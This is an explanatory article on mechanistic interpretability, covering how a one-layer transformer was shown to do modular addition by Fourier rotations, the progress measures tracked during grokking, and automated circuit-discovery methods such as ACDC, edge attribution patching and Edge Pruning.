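# Automating Mechanistic Interpretability and Finding Progress Measures That Do Not Depend on One Task

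## How one small network was analysed by hand, and why the method does not scale

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by identifying the internal parts responsible and how they work together. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit a set of examples. No one specifies the procedure that the trained network ends up using, so researchers try to work out that procedure from the weights.

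In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost completely how a very small network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They then used this understanding to watch the ability form during training, thousands of steps before it showed in the test results. The analysis took a great deal of manual labour, and they wrote that larger models would seem to require automated analysis and measures of progress that do not depend on one task, neither of which they had.

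### The parts of a transformer

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and numbers in this network. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every possible token. The vectors then pass through one or more layers, each with two kinds of component.

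An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds in a weighted mix of the information at those positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each number in the result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons, and a neuron's value on a particular input is its activation. In the addition network the non-linear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the last vector into logits, one score for every possible answer, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

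A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a given behaviour. The basic test of whether a part belongs to a circuit is ablation, in which researchers replace the part's contribution with zero, an average or its value on another input, and measure what changes. The part need not be a whole head or layer. Nanda and colleagues mostly ablated waves, for reasons explained below with the algorithm.

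### Grokking and hidden progress

They chose their task because of a puzzling result in *Grokking*, by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who had trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of operation tables. In the most extreme case, the operation was division modulo 97 and half of the table was training data. The network got the training half almost perfectly right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step one million. Power and colleagues named this grokking, meaning that a network generalises to unseen examples long after it has fitted the training examples.

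During the long flat stretch, the network might be searching at random until it finds the answer. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested that idea on a different task, sparse parity. The input is a string of *n* bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones at *k* secret positions is odd or even. The task gives no partial credit, because a guess with all but one of the positions right correlates with the labels no better than a guess with none right. As expected, training curves stay flat and then drop.

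But the pattern of successes did not look like luck. A random search sometimes succeeds early, yet in a million training runs Barak and colleagues saw none finish far ahead of the rest. How long a run took depended heavily on its initial weights and little on which examples it drew. Their mathematical analysis explains this pattern. At the start of training, the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) already pulls slightly harder on the secret positions than on the others, and training gradually amplifies that difference while loss and error stay flat. The largest change in any single weight since the start makes this process visible.

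Barak and colleagues called such quantities progress measures and formally defined them as any function of the training state that helps predict the time to convergence, meaning that the two are not statistically independent. They warned that this definition is easy to satisfy. For example, if a program tries hypotheses from a fixed list until one fits, its step counter is a progress measure. Nanda and colleagues used a stricter definition, in which a progress measure varies more smoothly than performance, changes before performance does, and is causally linked to the change in performance. A step counter fails the last condition because counting steps does not cause that change.

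### Addition as rotation

The network was trained to do addition modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and was tested on the rest. Each input has three tokens: the numbers *a* and *b*, and an equals sign, at whose position the network gives its answer. Each number is an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and its vectors have 128 entries. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or full passes through the training pairs. It used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so works against solutions that need large weights. Training accuracy reached 100% early, but test accuracy approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

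Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by placing them on a circle and rotating. It uses a few frequencies wₖ = 2πk/113, where the whole number *k* is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle.

1. The embedding matrix turns *a* into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), and *b* into cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb), for each frequency in use. These are the coordinates of two points on a circle.
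2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these values together and combine them by the school identities cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb). The result is the point for *a* + *b*. A sum above 112 carries on round the circle, so the remainder needs no separate step.
3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output matrices compute cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) = cos(wₖ(a+b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b))sin(wₖc). The factors that contain *c* are constants, so one matrix multiplication does this for all 113 candidates at once.
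4. The logit for *c* is the sum of these cosines over the frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. At a wrong answer they disagree and largely cancel.

Modulo 7, the last two steps fit into a small table. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. Only three frequencies exist, *k* = 1, 2 and 3, because higher values of *k* repeat the same cosines.

| Candidate *c* | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
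|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer would score only 0.38 higher than its neighbours 0 and 2, but with all three frequencies it scores 3.5 higher than every other answer.

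There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, and the network uses only five, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990. A candidate off by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.961) but scores −0.65 at k = 52.

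### The evidence for the algorithm

The discovery relied on the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves and shows how much of each frequency the list contains. The embedding matrix contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies, whereas a matrix with no periodic structure would contain a little of each. Later parts of the network used five of the six. The matrix that leads from the neurons to the logits consisted almost wholly of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five key frequencies, and the remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activations. Two of the four attention heads helped with the multiplications in step 2, and the other two mainly made the embedding's waves larger.

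A good fit to waves does not show that the network uses them to compute its answers. Ablation, which removes part of the network and measures the change in loss, can show whether it does. The full network's loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and uniform guessing among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
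| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Removing everything outside the proposed algorithm improved the network's performance, while removing the algorithm itself made it worse than guessing. This is about as strong as evidence for a circuit gets. The same algorithm appeared in four more runs from other random starting weights, though each run settled on its own three or four key frequencies. It also appeared in two-layer networks and in networks trained with other prime moduli. Networks trained with dropout (random silencing of neurons) instead of weight decay were a partial exception, because their embeddings lacked the clean, sparse pattern.

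### Two measures and three phases

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could check how much of it was present at earlier stages of training. For each candidate answer, the logits over all input pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform splits this table into three parts that add up to the whole: a constant; the key part, made of the 20 terms that express cos(wₖ(a+b)) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) at the five key frequencies; and the rest.

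- **Restricted loss** is the loss of the network when its logits consist of the constant and the key part, with the rest set to zero. It shows how well the network would do by rotation alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the *training* pairs when the logits consist of the constant and the rest, with the key part set to zero. It shows how well the network would do on familiar pairs without rotation.

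The second measure uses training pairs because removing the key frequencies there helps show whether the network is memorising or using rotation. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies and survive the loss of the five key ones, whereas answers that come from rotation fail. Test pairs would reveal little, because a network that has only memorised gets them wrong with or without the key frequencies.

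The two measures, plotted over training, show three phases. The first is memorisation, from epoch 0 to about 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while test loss and restricted loss stay high. The network is fitting its training examples without using the frequencies it will later depend on.

From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 the ordinary curves show nothing. Training loss is flat and so is test loss. Yet excluded loss climbs through the whole period, which means that the network answers more and more of its training pairs by rotation, and restricted loss starts to fall. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation. The sum of the squared weights falls as well, and they take that as a sign that weight decay drives the change, since rotation needs smaller weights than a memorised table does. An experiment without weight decay supports them: excluded loss never rose, and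 the network never grokked. (Dropout could stand in for weight decay in some runs. They also speculate that where others have seen grokking without any such pressure, sudden spikes in the loss known as slingshots played the same part.)

The third phase, cleanup, lasts from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling, the squared weights drop sharply, and test loss falls suddenly. The circuit is already in place, but leftover memorisation has kept test accuracy low by adding noise to the answers for unseen pairs. Weight decay now removes that memorisation. Most of the learning therefore happens before the jump in test accuracy that appears to mark it.

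All five runs had finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each. The gap between fitting and generalising also depends on the amount of data. With 60% or more of the pairs the network generalised at once, and with 10% or 20% it had not done so after 40,000 epochs. The division into phases varies with the set-up too. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler network, without attention, trained on addition modulo 23, and describes memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. The test loss falls steeply in the first stage while the weights are still growing, and weight decay becomes the dominant influence only in the second. In the 2023 network, the weights were already shrinking long before the test loss began to fall. Both accounts include the hidden build-up,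 but the boundaries between phases seem specific to particular training runs.

### Why the method stays with its task

The most obvious obstacle is labour. Nanda and colleagues write that the analysis "required significant amounts of manual effort", even though the network had only one layer and one task. The analysis also left questions open. Three years later, He and colleagues argued that earlier work had not fully explained how neurons tuned to single frequencies combine into a correct answer. In their network, each neuron's output contains the useful cosine and unwanted terms that depend on the neuron's phase, meaning how far its wave is shifted. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly round the circle, so the unwanted terms mostly cancel in the sum, much as individual errors cancel in a majority vote. But half-height peaks remain at twice each input, which in the modulo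 7 example would be 6 (3 + 3) and 3 (5 + 5). The network chooses the right answer only because that answer's peak is higher. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (November 2026) was still measuring the geometry of the original circuit, one key frequency at a time.

A harder problem to automate is the choice of basis, the set of patterns used to describe the weights. Fourier waves made the addition network understandable, but a person had to think of using them. Multiplication shows how much this choice matters. Power and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime *p* is the same task as adding modulo *p* − 1 with the symbols renamed, for a network that sees only bare symbols. Every non-zero number is a power of one suitable base, and multiplying powers means adding exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example,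 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A network could therefore learn multiplication with the same rotations that the addition network uses. Yet according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers who applied the ordinary Fourier transform to multiplication networks in 2024 reported that these used "all frequencies", with no clear sparse structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* instead analyses a trained transformer with waves that run along the exponents, because the ordinary transform takes the numbers in the wrong order for multiplication.

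The trick with powers does not work when the modulus is not prime, because division by some nonzero numbers is impossible. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) sorts the inputs into classes and gives each class its own local version of the Fourier account. For selected moduli this explains "a substantial fraction" of the network's representations and logits, much less than the Fourier account explains for addition. Changing the architecture seems to matter less than changing the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same periodic features and trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, but the images stood for numbers and the task was again modular addition.

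Networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) named the rotation method the "Clock" and discovered a second method for modular addition, the "Pizza". Different training settings or starting weights can produce one or the other, so even on the original task an analyst has to check which algorithm the network learned before relying on a measure built for one of them.

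The method also depends on the addition network having a single circuit. Everything else in that network is residue from memorisation, so deleting it improves the loss. In a language model, the same deletion would remove the circuits for everything else the model can do. This would ruin most of its predictions, and it would be hard to attribute a change in the resulting loss to the circuit being studied.

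Finally, the researchers computed restricted and excluded loss after training, because both measures need the key frequencies, which differ from run to run and were read off the finished network. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues mention computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which gave broadly similar curves. This version does not need the finished network, but it still requires knowing in advance that the network will use Fourier waves.

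### What a replacement would require

Nanda and colleagues identify two gaps in their own work. First, they say that task-independent progress measures and methods for automating the analysis "seem necessary to scale to other, larger models". Second, their measures change before the transition but do not show when it will happen. They say that a "general notion of criticality", which would allow such a forecast, is missing.

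In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues described how the approach might still reach large models, depending on how interpretability research turns out. If researchers learn to explain significant portions of a large model's behaviour, they can repeat the 2023 procedure and use the parts of each mechanism as progress measures. Nanda and colleagues thought it unclear whether this would happen, or even whether everything such models do has an explanation that humans can follow. If researchers can fully explain only small models and recover fragments of large ones, they can use the small models to work out what to measure in the large. Nanda and colleagues found this "relatively plausible", since work on how language models pick up patterns from their context had already gone that way. If researchers find no understandable mechanisms in large models, they could build measures on the output of automated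 analysis, even though no human understands that output. They could also look for task-independent measures, perhaps by testing candidates on many small networks whose algorithms are known, and then apply them to large models.

Opinion on the first scenario has since split. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda runs, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful problems. That July, Nanda had told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he no longer hoped for a full account of a model, but for an account of most of its concepts most of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* takes the opposite side, arguing that the search for simple and rigorously faithful circuits has made plenty of progress.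 The dispute matters for progress measures because researchers who expect to understand less of a large model's mechanisms have to rely more on measures that don't require knowing them.

Candidates differ in how much a person must have in hand before computing them. From most to least:

1. **The algorithm.** Restricted and excluded loss belong here. So does a measure of how sparse the weights are in Fourier terms, which Nanda and colleagues also plotted: the arithmetic uses only the weights, but the choice of Fourier terms comes from knowing the algorithm.
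2. **A located circuit.** One knows which components carry out the behaviour, perhaps from an automated search, without knowing how they compute it. One can then ablate them at successive moments in training and record how much the behaviour suffers.
3. **Labelled test data.** One has questions with known answers that exercise the ability, and no knowledge of the network's interior. Test loss is the obvious example, and in grokking it is also the curve that stays uninformative longest.
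4. **Training data only.** One can run the network on its training examples and study its loss, gradients or activations, without having said which ability one is looking for.
5. **Weights only.** The sum of squared weights is one example, and the largest change in any weight since the start, from Barak and colleagues, is another.

Anyone could apply the measures near the bottom to any model, but these measures have no built-in connection to a particular ability. In the addition network, the squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, so someone watching only that curve would have known that something was changing, but not that it was addition. Barak and colleagues could infer more from their equally simple quantity because they knew from a mathematical analysis of parity that the weights at the secret positions would drift furthest.

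## Finding the circuit for a behaviour automatically

Researchers have made the most progress in automating the search for the parts of a trained network that produce a given behaviour. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the routine that researchers had been following by hand. Researchers choose a behaviour, collect prompts that bring it out, and choose a metric for it. They divide the network into units and connections, then run repeated patching experiments and remove the parts that the behaviour does not depend on. Conmy and colleagues wrote a program for this last step. People still make the earlier choices, and the resulting circuit depends heavily on them.

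### Prompts, metric and graph

Each pair of prompts has a clean prompt that brings out the behaviour and an altered prompt that has the same form but lacks the detail the behaviour depends on. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, studied subject-verb agreement by pairing "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". A language model should continue the first with "are" and the second with "is". Activation patching is ablation that replaces an activation with its value from the run on the other prompt.

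This pairing limits what a search can find, because patching a component changes nothing if its output is the same on both prompts. Conmy and colleagues ran into this problem in small test networks whose circuits they already knew. The search missed every component that depended only on position unless they scrambled the information about word order in the altered inputs.

The metric turns the model's output into a single number. One common choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Another is KL divergence, which compares the model's predictions for every possible next token before and after a change. It multiplies each token's original probability *p* by log(*p*/*q*), where *q* is the probability after the change, and sums the results. The total is zero if the predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

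KL divergence works for any prompt because it needs no list of right and wrong answers. It also penalises a subnetwork for doing the task either better or worse than the full model. A search that maximises the logit difference can end with a subnetwork that outperforms the model and so describes it poorly. On one task where the full model's logit difference was about 4, Conmy and colleagues found subnetworks that scored over 15.

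Each attention head and MLP layer in a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and every later component takes that total as input. The graph therefore has an edge, or direct connection, from each component to every later one. An attention head has three inputs: queries and keys, which together set how much weight each position gets, and values, which supply the content that the head copies. If these inputs are counted separately, the graph for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 120 million weights, has 32,491 edges connecting its 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, input and output.

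Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can cut a single edge between two components. To cut the edge from *u* to *v*, the researcher subtracts *u*'s original output from the total that *v* reads and adds *u*'s output on the altered prompt. Other components still read *u*'s original output. A circuit is then a set of edges left intact while all the others carry altered values, and it is faithful if the model still behaves as it did before.

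### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found by hand a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the average logit difference was 3.56. Altered versions of the sentences contained three unrelated names, so they had no obvious answer.

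They worked backwards from the output with a technique called path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes.

1. **Which heads write the answer?** They patched the direct route from each head to the logits. Patching three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads give most of their weight to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it gave all its weight to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.
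2. **What directs the name movers to "Mary"?** They patched the routes into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. Without the signal from these four, the name movers gave more weight to "John".
3. **Where does that signal come from?** They patched the routes into the values of those four heads. This led to heads that act at the second "John". Some of them give weight to the first "John", and others to the word just after it. What they pass on is mainly the position of the first "John" and not the name itself.

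In effect, the model detects that "John" occurs twice, suppresses it, and copies the remaining name. If this account is right, repeating the *other* name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the model made this error 0.4% of the time.

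Two heads complicated the search by pushing against the right answer, perhaps to limit the penalty when the model is wrong. Backup heads complicated it too: when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference by itself.

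### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues' program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), applies one test to every edge.

1. Run the model on the altered prompts and store every component's output. Start with all edges intact.
2. List the components from the output back to the input.
3. Take the first component on the list and cut one of the edges leading into it, starting with edges from the latest layers. Run the model on the clean prompts, with all earlier cuts still in place.
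4. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the cut-down model. If this last cut raised it by less than a threshold τ, make the cut permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.
5. Test the component's other incoming edges in the same way, then move to the next component, until none is left.

Working backwards saves effort because a component that has lost all its outgoing edges cannot affect the output, so its incoming edges can be removed too.

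The threshold τ sets the size of the circuit. On the indirect-object task, τ = 0.0575 left a circuit with nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. With τ at about 0.004, ACDC kept 443 edges. It found the heads that push against the right answer only at such low thresholds, where it also kept several heads that the manual analysis did not include. No theory determines the correct threshold, so researchers usually try many.

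The best-known result concerns the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and continues with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had worked out by hand how it does so. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, which has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' encoding, so ACDC found about a quarter of it. The 68 edges covered all five of the circuit's types of component.

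That run used one threshold and a task-specific metric, the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. The results were less favourable when Conmy and colleagues scored, across all thresholds, how well ACDC separated the manual circuit's edges from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ACDC scored 0.85 on Greater-Than with KL divergence but only 0.46 with the task-specific metric. On a task about completing Python documentation, the scores with the two metrics were almost equal, at 0.98 and 0.97. The replacement values also mattered. On two small networks with known circuits, ACDC recovered every edge when it replaced values with zeros but did badly when it used values from altered inputs. Conmy and colleagues conclude that the method is not robust.

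ACDC can also miss redundant components. Suppose two heads output *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and a later layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), which is 1 if either head outputs 1. On a prompt where both heads output 1, cutting the first edge changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. The second edge is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit includes only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit are a real example of this redundancy.

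The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Patching *k* parts on *n* prompts takes on the order of *n* × *k* forward passes, or runs of the model, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes. Patching every edge of GPT-2 small on 200 prompts would take about 6.5 million passes. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt, reports that ACDC needed about five hours for one prompt on GPT-2 Large, which is about six times the size of GPT-2 small. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so CodeLlama-13B has 3.9 million edges, about 120 times as many as GPT-2 small. Each pass also takes about a hundred times as much computation, so the same search would take on the order of ten thousand times as long.

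### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by estimating what each would show. Let *M* be the metric and *e* the value that an edge carries. Patching the edge changes the metric by *M*(*e*altered) − *M*(*e*clean). If the metric changed along a straight line as *e* changed, this difference would equal the distance moved times the slope:

*M*(*e*altered) − *M*(*e*clean) ≈ (*e*altered − *e*clean) · ∂*M*/∂*e*

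The slope ∂*M*/∂*e* is the gradient at the clean value. Since *e* is a list of numbers, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The result is the first-order term of a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point using its slope there, then its curvature, and so on.

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the model, however many there are. The forward pass on the altered prompt gives every altered value, and the one on the clean prompt gives every clean value. The backward pass, which training uses to work out how to adjust the weights, gives all the slopes, or gradients. The score for the edge from *u* to *v* is the change in *u*'s output times the gradient at *v*'s input.

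Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2023, and Syed, Rager and Conmy turned it into a search method called edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). EAP scores every edge in the model's computational graph and keeps the top *k*. They compared it with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand, and EAP matched those circuits better on two of them.

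This is surprising because the estimates were poor. On the Python documentation task, the estimated effects explained only 27% of the variation in the true ones (R² = 0.27), and EAP tended to overstate effects by a factor of about two. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes EAP's success to the fact that a search only needs to rank the edges correctly, and the sizes of the scores matter less. Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone, and they recommended this combination.

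### Where the slope misleads

The slope describes the metric only near the clean value, and patching can move far from that value. For example, the metric *M*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1) rises with *x* until *x* = 1 and is flat after that. If *x* is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the slope at *x* = 2 is zero, so EAP estimates the effect as (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and would discard the edge, even though the whole result depends on it.

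Averaging the slope over the whole path from 0 to 2 fixes the problem. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the estimate is (0 − 2) × ½ = −1, the true effect. This method is called integrated gradients. In practice, a computer approximates the average by sampling a few points along the path. Five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) have slopes 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is −0.8.

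Hanna and colleagues built this into a method called EAP-IG. Averaging along a separate path for each edge would take a lot of computation, so they instead mix the input embeddings of the clean and altered prompts in five different proportions, run the model on each mixture, and average the gradients. This takes roughly five times as many gradient calculations as EAP, but *Query Circuits* still measured under ten seconds per prompt for both methods on GPT-2 Large. Because all the edges change together as the proportions change, the score of a single edge remains an estimate.

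Blending also makes KL divergence usable. EAP takes its gradients on the clean run, where the predictions have not changed yet, so KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and all its gradients are zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small and scored the faithfulness of the circuits each method found. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on altered prompts. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task.

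- On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it chose had no intact connection to the input. Every other method gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which the task cannot do without.
- On naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges. EAP's circuit was only halfway there.
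- On the indirect-object task with logit difference as the metric, neither did well. Both levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from true patching effects quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG outperformed EAP because it was better at picking out the few dozen most important edges, which largely determine whether a small circuit works. Its errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the true one.

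*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimate in another way, by adding the next term of the Taylor series, ½δᵀ*H*δ. Here δ is the change in the activation and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. One extra backward pass gives this term without computing *H* in full. The curvature that matters comes from the whole network after the patched component. Earlier fixes used the component's own curvature, which was almost unrelated to this downstream curvature (a correlation of 0.04).

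A single correction of this kind would not help with min(*x*, 1), because the curvature at *x* = 2 is also zero. It can also overshoot. On the indirect-object task in the model Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang therefore offer a version that splits the change into several steps and corrects each one, which reduced the error on that task to 18%.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the average error for the five most important components on the indirect-object task fell from 19.8% to 8.4% with one step and to 3.5% with five. On factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, it fell only from 60.8% to 56.9%. A reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate, shows which components need correcting. On GPT-2 small, correcting only those components gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. All these scores are for components, mostly attention heads, so they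 show which heads matter but not which connections between them matter.

### Learning which edges to keep

Every method so far scores edges one by one, although the importance of an edge depends on which others are present. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, search for the whole set together. They give each edge a mask *z* between 0 and 1, and the component at its end receives

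*z* × (clean value) + (1 − *z*) × (altered value).

A mask of 1 leaves the edge intact and a mask of 0 cuts it. Gradient descent adjusts the masks, but not the model's weights, to keep the KL divergence from the full model low while pushing the share of cut edges towards a target. At the end, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1.

With edge masks alone, the training had trouble removing enough edges, so Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each component a mask that can switch off all its outgoing edges together. Each component reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of as one running total, which takes a lot of memory.

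"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" tests the method on two known circuits built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes what fraction of the symbols so far are *x*, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. ACDC had also recovered them exactly with zeros as replacement values, so this test shows that Edge Pruning is sound but not that it is better than ACDC.

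The methods differ more clearly on the indirect-object task. Bhaskar and colleagues used 30 sentence patterns, where Conmy and colleagues had used one, and used each method to cut about 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, where lower is better. They gave 0.69 as the KL divergence for random guessing between the two names.

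| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 5.2 hours | 0.88 in 11.3 hours | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 in 21 seconds | 3.66 in 43 seconds | 3.78 in 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 46 minutes | 0.22 in 49 minutes | 0.20 in 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's running time barely grows with the number of prompts because the number of training steps is fixed, so it is faster than EAP with 100,000 prompts. The other two methods did worse than guessing. EAP looks far weaker here than in Syed and colleagues' tests, partly because they measured agreement with manual circuits, while this comparison measures whether the circuit reproduces the model's predictions. The comparison also leaves out EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time and would have been a stronger baseline than EAP.

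Bhaskar and colleagues then ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100 GPUs. The model's task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "(not False) and True". They looked for one circuit using prompts that gave instructions and another using prompts that gave three worked examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
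| Circuit for instructions | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Circuit for examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each circuit uses less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within three points of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. The large overlap suggests that the model mostly uses the same mechanism in both cases. Despite the similar accuracy, each circuit gave the same answer as the full model only about 90% of the time on its own kind of prompt.

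### Cost, accuracy and model size

The choice between these methods depends mostly on how many prompts and how much computing power one has.

| Method | Cost | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | At least one run per edge | Tests each cut directly | Too slow for large models; depends on threshold and order |
| EAP | Three passes in total | Fastest | Misses edges where the slope is flat |
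| EAP-IG | About five times EAP | Nearly as fast, more faithful | Still an estimate |
| Edge Pruning | A training run | Most faithful in the tests above | Needs much memory |

Attribution is hard to beat for a quick first ranking, and EAP-IG is the better default because it takes only seconds longer. ACDC now makes most sense as a second pass over a graph that another method has already reduced. Edge Pruning is worth the computation when there are many varied prompts or when the circuit has to reproduce the model closely. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that methods based on learned masks introduce randomness and are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. However, Bhaskar and colleagues got consistent sparsity and faithfulness from different random starting masks.

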